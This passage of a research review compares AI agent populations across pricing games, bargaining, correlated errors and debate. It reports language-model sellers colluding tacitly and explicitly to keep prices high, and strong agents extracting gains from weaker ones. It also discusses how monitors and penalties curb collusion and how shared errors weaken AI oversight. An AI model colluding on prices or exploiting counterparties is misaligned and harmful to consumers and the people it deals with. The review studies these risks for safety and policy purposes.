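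| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 32B models, both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 32B and 14B, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Two 32B models, one patient and one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two 32B models, only one seeing its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two 32B models, both impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |

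Replacing a large model with a small one saved customers almost nothing. Prices took more than twice as long to settle, but customers didn't benefit from the delay in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail. Over its first 344 rounds, the large model charged $1.82 on average and the small one $1.89, both more than either model charged once prices had settled.

The difference in size seems to have made the large model a leader and the small model a follower. The large model changed its price 48 times in those 344 rounds, and its stated reason was often to avoid a price war. The small model changed its price 83 times and gradually learned to follow the large one. A follower only has to copy the leader's price, while two equal sellers have to find a common price by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a gap in capability can stabilize collusion.

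The large model then undercut its follower. Once the small model had committed to a range of $1.80 to $1.85, the large one moved to $1.75, close enough not to provoke a response. At final prices of $1.75 and $1.80, the market's demand formula gives the firm with the large model about 15% more profit than the firm with the small one. Customers still paid a collusive price.

Other differences lowered prices by removing a seller's reason not to undercut its rival or its ability to respond to the rival's prices. In one experiment, an impatient seller's prompt told it to consider only the current round, so the risk of a later price war didn't deter it. It settled at about $1.60, and its patient competitor, no longer able to reach $1.80, stayed at $1.65. In the other experiment, one seller couldn't see its rival's prices and kept charging $1.60 regardless of what its rival did. The informed seller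 tried raising its price to $1.65, got no response, and then undercut its competitor at $1.55.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the lower prices to differences between the sellers, but impatience alone could explain the patience result. Two patient sellers charged 22% above the competitive price, a mixed pair charged 10% above it, and two impatient sellers charged the competitive price. Making one seller impatient therefore lowered prices about half as much as making both impatient, with no sign of an additional benefit from the sellers being different. The data experiment did not include a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices, so it also leaves open whether the difference itself lowered prices.

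The size experiment also has a gap, because it didn't pair two 14-billion-parameter models. If two such models would have competed hard, then the large model in the mixed pair led the small one to collude. If they would have colluded as much as the mixed pair did, size made no difference. Either way, a regulator would gain nothing by asking one of the two firms to use a smaller model.

High prices were harder to disrupt with a newer model. Keppo and colleagues repeated the patience and data experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, compared with 36% when one was impatient and 42% when one lacked data. The monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive one, so all three pairs charged more than a monopolist would.

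A capability gap wider than the one between 14 and 32 billion parameters might still prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues also paired the 32-billion model with Q-learning, a much simpler program that learns from a table of past profits and can't reason about its competitor. Prices in these pairs never stabilized within 1,000 rounds. The language model tried to establish a stable high price, but the simpler program kept switching between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own. At the end, the lower of the two prices was 2% above the competitive level if the simpler program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still learning. A language model weak enough to miss its competitor's signals might have a similar effect, though a firm would have little reason to choose one.

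Adding sellers, which looks like a simpler remedy, worked less well than the published percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measured all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in the same kind of market. The four sellers charged $1.63, which is 23% more, so by that measure they colluded about as much as two sellers did.

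### Mixing models from different makers

Lee's own experiment varied which company made the sellers' models. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning set as low as possible: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. There were 11 kinds of market, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. In four kinds, all sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one model and two used another. In the last, each of the four sellers used a different model. The table shows the results for the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if a seller changed its price noticeably in no more than five of those rounds.

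| Market | Collusion index | Average index of the same models' unmixed markets | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
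| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Mixing by itself did not lower collusion. The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the unmixed ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with Gemini and Claude had a higher index than either model's unmixed market. Of the 11 markets, it came closest to a full monopoly, and it left customers about as badly off as a monopoly would.

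Each model's opening price and the point at which it stops adjusting explain the result. In all runs, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both then cut their prices for about 30 rounds and largely stopped. Because Gemini starts and stops higher, it tends to hold the market at a high price, and any partner that also stops adjusting stays there too. Claude starts lower, so when DeepSeek undercuts it early, the market settles at a lower price.

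Markets without GPT-5 nano, the least stable model, settled in 102 of 120 runs, but markets with it settled in only 11 of 100. GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their competitors' prices, and the competitors reacted, which kept prices moving. This instability helped customers in some markets and hurt them in others. When GPT was paired with Claude, customers got 85% of the benefit of moving from monopoly to competition, but when it was paired with Gemini, they got only 15%. When all four sellers used GPT, the average price drifted up to 2.62, well above the monopoly price.

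Lee chose the cheapest models to keep capability roughly equal, but GPT-5 nano was far cheaper than the others. Its input price was $0.05 per million tokens, compared with $0.25 to $1.00 for the rest, so it may also have been the weakest. If so, part of the apparent difference between makers could be due to capability. Even then, a weak model wouldn't be a good safeguard. The GPT sellers earned less than their partners in every two-model market, so their owners bore the cost of any disruption they caused.

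The market with one seller from each company provides the strongest evidence for mixing. Its index was near zero, and its customers got 94% of the benefit of competition. The result was almost the same in both batches of runs, and it remained statistically significant on one of Lee's tests after correction for testing seven mixtures at once. None of the other six effects remained significant after that correction. Since this was the only market with more than two models, Lee's results can't show whether variety or one particular combination lowered the prices.

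In markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept prices high but DeepSeek profited more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and this six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to more than a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its own price only about one time in five when a competitor had newly undercut it. In the detailed run by Keppo and colleagues, the large model set the price and then undercut its follower, so it both led and profited. A firm's profit in these markets depends more on whether its price ends up slightly below that of a competitor that doesn't respond than on whether its model leads.

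Pairing models from different makers didn't reduce collusion under another form of competition either. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI-run firms choose how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each taking one product. The researchers rated this from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). Pairs of the same model averaged 2.98, and pairs from different makers averaged 3.22. The highest-rated pair, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 3.60, although each model had scored below 3 when paired with itself.

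Some evidence favours mixing. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, found that groups mixing two models colluded less than the weighted average of single-model groups.

Uniform groups of strong models can collude. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Since Anthropic gives no results for weaker or mixed groups, the experiment supports concern about uniform scaling but can't show that a mix would be safer.

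Enforced rules may reduce collusion more than the choice of models does. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a program that monitored public market data for signs of collusion and imposed warnings, fines and, in a few cases, suspensions. Fines could take 35%, 75% or all of a round's profit. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, and the average collusion rating fell for every pair of models, mixed or not. A written ban in the prompt had little effect, with severe collusion still in 44% of runs. But when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices for two patient sellers fell almost to cost. A prompt may therefore work for one model and market and fail in another, while a fine changes which behavior is profitable.

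### Strong agents bargaining with weak ones

A weaker seller in the pricing game can lose profit to a competitor, while a weaker agent in bargaining can lose money directly to the other party in the deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's staff about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee got an agent and a budget of $100. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat system without consulting the people they represented.

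Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Staff exchanged goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, where the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison isolates capability much better than most because both models came from the same company and were assigned at random.

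In the mixed markets, Opus users each completed about two more deals than Haiku users. After accounting for differences between items, Anthropic estimates that a seller got $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, and a buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the owner and for $65 when Opus did.

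People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus outcome higher and 11 the Haiku outcome, without knowing which model had produced which. That split could easily be chance. Complaints would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of harm. A regulator would need to compare prices for similar goods across many deals, as Anthropic did.

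An earlier simulation with larger sums and wider gaps produced similar results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and property. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. The study compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing it analysed. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, agreed on an average discount of 6% from the retail price. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from a weaker model, it paid between 7% and 14% less than when it bought from its own copy. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

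Sellers lose a larger share of their profit than of their revenue, because the cost of the goods stays the same. Weak sellers' revenue fell by 9.5% on average. If the goods cost a seller 80% of the price, a fall of that size would cut its profit by almost half.

The weak models in this comparison came from different makers than the strong one, so differences between makers could explain part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also ran a tournament among six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers, which supports the idea that capability affects results within one model family. All of these models are old now, but Project Deal found the same pattern with newer ones.

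### What uniform scaling would change

If a capability gap causes the harm, giving everyone the same model should remove it, whether that model is the stronger or the weaker one. A fair test needs to include both cases, as Liang and Xu (2026) do in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and delay reduces the value of the deal. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. Liang and Xu tested these two in every combination, with 240 negotiations for each. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint gain.

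| | Small model buys | Large model buys |
|---|---|---|
| Small model sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Large model sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The capability gap harmed the weaker side. A small buyer got 41.9% against a small seller but 35.2% against a large one, a loss of 6.7 points. A small seller kept 58.1% against a small buyer but 47.7% against a large one, a loss of 10.4 points. GPT-5.2 gained partly by holding out longer. As a seller, it took 0.43 more rounds on average to reach a deal than GPT-5-mini did.

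The table also suggests that firms would end up with uniform scaling even if nobody planned it. Whichever model the other side uses, each side gets a larger share by switching to the large one. But if both switch, the buyer gets 37.9% instead of 41.9%, and the seller gains those four points. The mixed pairs captured about as much of the possible value as the uniform ones, 96.8% compared with 96.1%. Much of the benefit from upgrading therefore comes at the other side's expense, and both sides pay more for the larger model.

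The price estimates from Project Deal support the same conclusion. An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45. If the two effects add up, prices in an all-Opus market would be only about 23 cents higher than in an all-Haiku market. The people with Haiku lost out because others had a better model. Anthropic didn't run an all-Haiku market, so this is only a calculation. Such a market might also have produced fewer or less suitable trades.

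Equally capable agents can still divide the gain unevenly. Liang and Xu also paired the leading models of three makers. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max sold to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the seller kept 21% of the gain. With the roles reversed, Gemini kept 39% as the seller. Even when two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer took 91% on average. Uniform scaling would remove the advantage that comes from a better model of the same family, but firms would still gain or lose depending on whose model they chose and whether they were buying or selling.

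Higher capability does reduce some harms. Every prompt told the agents to reject contracts that would lose money. Among the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations still ended in a contract on which one side expected a loss, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Most of these negotiations were between copies of the same model, so a stronger opponent was generally not the cause. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36%. Zhu and colleagues saw similar failures, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeding its budget in about 12% of cases.

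Equal capability therefore doesn't make a population of weak agents safe. Liang and Xu recommend automated checks that stop an agent from accepting a loss-making contract. These checks are much simpler than a strong model, and they would also protect weak agents in a mixed market from the worst deals. But they wouldn't stop a strong agent from taking most of the gain in a contract that leaves the weak agent a small profit.

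Instructions can matter more than capability. Liang and Xu varied how patient each agent was and told both sides about it. In negotiations between the two GPT models, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was much more patient and 26% when the seller was. That gap of about 40 points is more than twice the 17 points between the buyer's best and worst results in the table. A firm with a weaker model could offset some of its disadvantage by instructing the model to wait longer, at least until its opponents did the same. But in Project Deal, owners who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic had accounted for their higher asking prices.

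Several proposals would reduce the harm without giving everyone the strongest model. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that widely available consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate for their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses basic agent services for everyone, as well as credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. It says an easy solution is unlikely.

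Matching agents by capability would divide a mixed population into several nearly uniform groups. That should limit exploitation between models of the same family, but differences between models from different makers would remain. People with weak agents would also have fewer trading partners, and they would still need protection from contracts that lose them money. Matching would not stop collusion either, since two equal sellers in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues kept prices as high as an unequal pair did.

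A basic service raises the minimum without removing the gap, so its value depends on who uses it. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, small-model sellers facing large-model buyers gained 14 points of share when they switched to the large model. Small-model buyers facing large-model sellers gained less than 3 points from the same upgrade. Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered more for sellers. On that evidence, a public agent would help small suppliers more than shoppers. But in Project Deal, where ordinary people traded household goods, buyers gained nearly as much from a stronger agent as sellers did.

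## Measurements of whether large and small models make the same mistakes

A backup system protects people only if it is right in some of the cases where the main system is wrong. Suppose a large model in a hospital ward decides whether an alarm is real and is wrong on 5% of inputs, while a small model that checks it is wrong on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of inputs, so the small model is right in four out of five cases where the large one fails. If the small model fails on every input where the large one does, both are wrong on 5% of inputs, and the check catches none of the large model's errors.

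Disagreements between the two models are also less useful when the errors are nested. With independent errors, the models disagree on 23% of inputs, and the large model is wrong in 4 of those 23 percentage points. With nested errors, they disagree on 15%, and the large model is right every time, so nurses who check the disagreements never find a mistake by the large model.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, gives a formula for the limit. A system that picks one of its members' answers can't be more accurate than 1 − β, where β is the share of queries that every member gets wrong. In the ward, the limit is 99% if the errors are independent and 95% if they are nested. The large model already reaches 95% alone.

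A small model can be a better backup for a large model than a second large model, even if it makes four times as many mistakes overall. For example, if the first large model fails on 5% of inputs and the second shares 60% of those failures, both fail on 3% of inputs. If the backup is instead a small model that is right on more than 40% of the first model's failures, both fail on less than 3%.

Errors that models share are hard to notice in use because the models' agreement looks like confirmation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in an ambiguous or new situation as a possible warning sign.

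### Three ways to measure shared errors

The simplest measure is raw agreement, such as the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. This share rises with accuracy even if the models' errors are independent. Two such models agree on 82% of questions if each is 90% accurate, but on only 50% if each is 50% accurate.

Error consistency corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what the two accuracies alone would produce:

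k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

An earlier measure of error similarity gives independent models a score of 0 and models with identical errors a score of 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended it to CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

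Correcting for accuracy can mislead when the two models differ in capability. The nested pair in the ward has a k of only 0.35, because a model that errs on 20% of inputs can't have the same errors as one that errs on 5%. The two large models that share 60% of their failures have a k of 0.58. The mixed pair therefore looks more diverse, even though its small model fails on every input the large model gets wrong, while the second large model correctly handles 40% of the first one's failures. For a mix of levels, a more informative measure is the share of the strong model's failures that the weak model handles correctly.

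Hard questions can also make unrelated models look alike. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and on the hard half each is right half the time, independently of the other. Both are 75% accurate, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, they would both be wrong on 6.25% of questions. They are actually both wrong on 12.5%, which gives a k of 0.33.

To remove this effect, researchers fit an equation much like the one Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks, but with a separate difficulty for each item. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used

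P(model j gets item i right) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how sharply the item separates more able models from less able ones, and Φ is a similar S-shaped curve. They subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated these residuals between models. In the example with easy and hard questions, this correlation would be zero.

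A backup can work poorly even when the correlation after this adjustment is zero. In the same example, the second model corrects only half of the first one's errors, although its accuracy would suggest 75%. It makes no difference to the patient whether both models missed an alarm because of their shared training or because the alarm was hard to interpret. The unadjusted rate of joint failure therefore determines how much protection there is, while the adjusted figure helps explain why the models fail together.

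### More capable models look more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared every model with those from other developers on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the academic test MMLU) and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks). On both tests, CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which have been trained to follow requests.

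This is a reason to worry about uniform scaling, since a population of strong models may share more blind spots than a population of weak ones. Goel and colleagues didn't compare models from different accuracy groups with each other, so this isn't evidence for mixing levels. The models also all predate February 2025.

A smaller comparison by Goel and colleagues suggests that instruction tuning contributes to the similarity between models' mistakes. Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B come from different developers and have roughly equal accuracy. Their CAPA was 0.04 before instruction tuning and 0.17 after it. The researchers suspect that developers use similar data for instruction tuning.

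Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, instead measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and, on Hugging Face, architecture and size.

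Models from different companies can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

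### What remains after adjusting for difficulty

Neither measure includes a term for the difficulty of each question. Jo and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Kim study, reanalysed both measures using 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. Most pairs of models were positively correlated, but the correlations shrank a great deal once the analysis included question difficulty, and some became slightly negative.

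How much this counts against the earlier findings depends on what "difficulty" includes. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as its own item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a hard item. If nearly all models have learned the same misconception from similar training data, the adjustment attributes their shared error to the question's difficulty. That is reasonable for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it can hide mistakes that nearly all models make. This way of measuring difficulty may also explain why Goel and colleagues concluded instead that difficulty was not a major cause of similarity. They grouped questions by how many models got them right and found about the same similarity in every group, except for a slight rise among the hardest questions.

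The adjustment also depends on which models are in the sample, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them seemed to vanish, but they reappeared as the sample expanded to include other developers' models. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simple kind of prediction program, that estimated whether people earned more than $50,000. Their similarity showed only when the sample included other kinds of program. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so a result near zero doesn't show that models fail independently.

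*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026), a larger analysis covering 395 models and 27,842 questions, found an even sharper drop. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, and the median correlation left after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. These figures are on different scales, so they can't be read as before-and-after values of one quantity. The study comes from Future Shock, a small outfit, and lists an AI co-author, Beacon Bot. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare, and the released data isn't detailed enough for others to repeat the whole analysis. The result is more credible because Jo and colleagues found the same general pattern by a similar method.

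Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models, which avoids gaps in the data. After the adjustment, a small correlation of 0.068 (uncertainty range 0.039 to 0.093) remained between model families. Difficulty therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the shared failures in these tests.

The two studies reached different results on whether models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. Zinner grouped models that failed on the same questions, and these groups matched the developers hardly better than chance. In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that seemed to correspond to family and contributor. Different samples could explain the different results. Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of one another, which would make models in the same family more alike there.

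Systems can also fail together because they receive the same misleading input. In one of Zinner's stress tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. The inputs were deliberately extreme, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Two remedies that did not work

Benchmarks record each model's answers separately, but agents often work in teams. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed scientific papers over five rounds. In the coding teams, one agent wrote a program and four others reviewed its security, correctness, efficiency and readability.

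Teamwork cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among the programs that the reviewers considered ready to use, several kinds of flaw became more common from round to round, such as redirecting users to unchecked web addresses. Many of the same flaws became more common in teams using different underlying models, so an attacker who learned to exploit one team's code might be able to exploit another's. In paper reviewing, the gap between favoured and disfavoured research areas widened over the rounds, and the same areas were disfavoured whichever model the team used.

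Ganesh and colleagues tested two ways to make the teams more diverse. One was to rerun the same models with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a model's output. This changed the wording of the code and some of the scores, but the same failures recurred. The other was to build teams from different model families. For coding, they tried all six writer-reviewer pairings of three different models, and certain flaws still grew.

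Some of this comes from agents influencing one another, which is a separate problem from starting with the same blind spots. The mixed teams also combined different model families and were not designed to test capability level. Their results show that using models from several makers isn't enough by itself, but they don't establish whether a team of large and small models would do better.

### Whether a capability gap separates errors

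Kim and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of capability level from that of developer, because they estimated the effects of several differences at once. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. Agreement was 2.2 points lower when the difference in size was one standard deviation larger. By that estimate, the size difference would have to grow by about three standard deviations to reduce agreement as much as a change of developer does.

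The table uses their estimates to show how predicted agreement on errors varies with accuracy for two models from different developers, with the other features held at their averages. "Strong" means one standard deviation above the average accuracy and "weak" means one below.

| Pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 45% | 74% |
| One strong, one weak | 38% | 58% |
| Two weak models | 39% | 52% |

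A strong model and a weak one agree less on their errors than two strong models do. Compared with two weak models, they agree barely less on one leaderboard and more on the other. The Hugging Face sample came from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, so its "weak" models weren't especially weak.

The difference may simply mean that weak models guess more. If a strong model picks a tempting wrong answer and a weak one picks another wrong answer at random, their agreement falls but neither is right. The disagreement could still alert someone to a problem. Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it can't show how often a weak model is right when a strong one is wrong.

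Another experiment by Goel and colleagues provides that figure. They trained four weak models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters and three strong ones with 7 to 9 billion on the same correctly labelled examples, then tested every weak-strong pair on 15 language tasks with two possible answers. On average, the strong models were wrong on 13.7% of questions and the weak ones on 20.8%. Both were wrong on 10.8%, so the weak model was right on only 21% of the questions that the strong one got wrong. If their errors had been independent, these last two figures would have been about 2.8% and 79%. The pairs were much closer to the nested case in the ward than to the independent one.

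The experiment may exaggerate the overlap because the averages combine easy and hard tasks, the models learned from the same examples, and any mistakes in the answer key would count as errors for both. Even so, a second strong model might have been more useful than the smaller one. Goel and colleagues found that training a model on a different random half of the data changed about 10% of its answers. If that holds for the strong models and their accuracy stays the same, half of those changes would correct an error. A retrained copy would then correct about 5 of the 13.7 points of error, or 36%, compared with 21% for the smaller model. This rough calculation suggests that different training data could reduce the overlap in errors more than a difference in size does.

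The clusters that Jo and colleagues found on Hugging Face support the same conclusion, because they were only weakly related to the models' overall accuracy. None of these studies has shown that models of different capability levels make different mistakes when they share a maker and training data. A direct test would take one family of models, trained on the same data at several sizes, and measure how often each smaller model is right when the largest is wrong. It would also need a second model of the largest size, trained on different data, to show whether it or a smaller model is the better backup.

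## Experiments on persuasion, pooled information and copying

Agents that read each other's messages can pass on mistakes, while agents that work separately can share only the mistakes they start with. A weak agent may adopt a strong one's correct answer, but a strong agent may also drop its correct answer because two weak ones disagree with it, and a shortcut that one agent finds may spread to the rest. If the devices in the hospital ward exchanged messages about whether an alarm was real, the value of a mix would depend on which devices changed the others' answers.

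### A debate between agents with different values

"Agentic neurodivergence", the proposal King's College London publicised in April 2026, relies on agents with different outlooks to keep one another in check. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment, where AI always acts in line with human values. They conclude that the best substitute is a population of imperfectly aligned systems that compete with one another.

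Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), describes an agent that runs a program in the background. The agent's answers settle if the program finishes and keep changing if it doesn't. A method that could tell whether any agent's answers will settle could then also tell whether any program will finish, so no such method exists. A second system built to control the agent would face similar limits, so adding layers of control doesn't help.

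The proof rules out a single test that works for every possible agent. Developers might still prove that a particular agent is safe, or use only designs that allow such a proof. The proof is also about whether an agent's answers settle, and an agent could settle on a harmful answer. It is not a reason to prefer diversity, because Franco and Gershenson's results show that no general test works for groups of diverse agents either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that the same unpredictability lets people and friendly AI systems counteract harmful ones. In the earlier version, however, they concluded from this unpredictability that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible.

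The case for diversity rests on a separate claim in the earlier version, that the probability of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number if their goals are unrelated. If each of five agents has an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. The proposal therefore works only if the remaining agents can stop any that turn harmful. It also requires the agents to fail independently, which is doubtful for models trained on much of the same text.

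The agents would differ in their goals. One might maximise overall welfare, another follow fixed rules, another seek the truth and another explore new ideas. This is diversity of values, and the agents could all be equally capable.

To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran debates on ten ethical questions, such as whether to allow assisted dying in any circumstance of suffering and how to stop the exploitation of natural resources "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". Agents took turns commenting, and a debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. One set of debates used commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and a human expert in AI ethics joined in to provoke them. The other used open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to argue for contrarian or extreme positions.

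The commercial models rarely shifted, and software that grouped the 1,029 comments by meaning found at most five clusters of opinion among them. The open models shifted often and reached more than 12 clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this as evidence that open models form a more resilient population, one less likely to converge on a single harmful view. They add that commercial models' rigidity could make them harder to correct if already misaligned.

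Diversity of opinion in a debate is weak evidence of safety. The provokers were trying to push other agents towards extreme positions, so a group that gave way to them, as an attacker would want, scored as diverse, while a group that kept defending human interests scored as uniform. None of the agents could do anything harmful. Some had instructions to pursue arbitrary goals unrelated to human values, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues didn't measure whether the other agents corrected them, so the claim that easily influenced models are easier to correct remains untested. They also caution that divergence risks misalignment if nobody controls it.

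The measure of changed opinions is also imprecise. Each comment gets a stability score, weighted 40% on meaning, 30% on emotional tone and 30% on text complexity. An agent can therefore appear to change its mind by making the same point more angrily and at greater length. A comment counts as a change if its score falls below a threshold, which depends on the spread of scores in each debate. If the scores are symmetrical, about a quarter of comments fall below the threshold whatever the agents argue, unless a fixed limit on the threshold applies.

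The comparison between commercial and open models has further problems. The open models faced two AI provokers, while the commercial models faced one human. That difference alone could explain some of the extra opinions. Neither group held debates without provokers for comparison. The commercial group also included Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, and the human influenced it more than any other model.

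Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues did not test the effect of capability. They list open models with between 1.1 billion and 671 billion parameters but never compare them by size. The smallest, TinyLlama, was one of the two provokers and apparently changed other agents' opinions, though it met more open disagreement than Mistral-OpenOrca did. A weak agent may therefore be able to change other agents' opinions if it argues persistently enough. Questions with a correct answer are a better way to test whether it moves them towards wrong answers.

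### When weak members drag a group down

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three models answer such questions. Each model answered alone, then read the others' reasoning and revised its answer twice, and the majority answer became the group's. Working alone, the strongest model, GPT-4o-mini, got 82.6% right on the academic test MMLU and 93.2% on school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B got 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral-7B got about 34% on both. The table shows each group's score from a majority vote on the initial answers and its score after the debate.

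| Group | MMLU, vote only | MMLU, after debate | Mathematics, vote only | Mathematics, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 81.4% | 82.2% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 82.6% | 81.0% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 65.0% | 68.0% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Three Llama | 61.6% | 57.8% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 65.8% | 58.8% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
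| Three Mistral | 33.6% | 24.4% | 43.6% | 46.4% |

One weak member among three did little harm to a group's score. After debate, both groups with two GPT agents scored within 1.4 points of the all-GPT group. The result was similar in the debates by Ferreira and colleagues, where replacing one strong model with a weak one lowered the score by two points.

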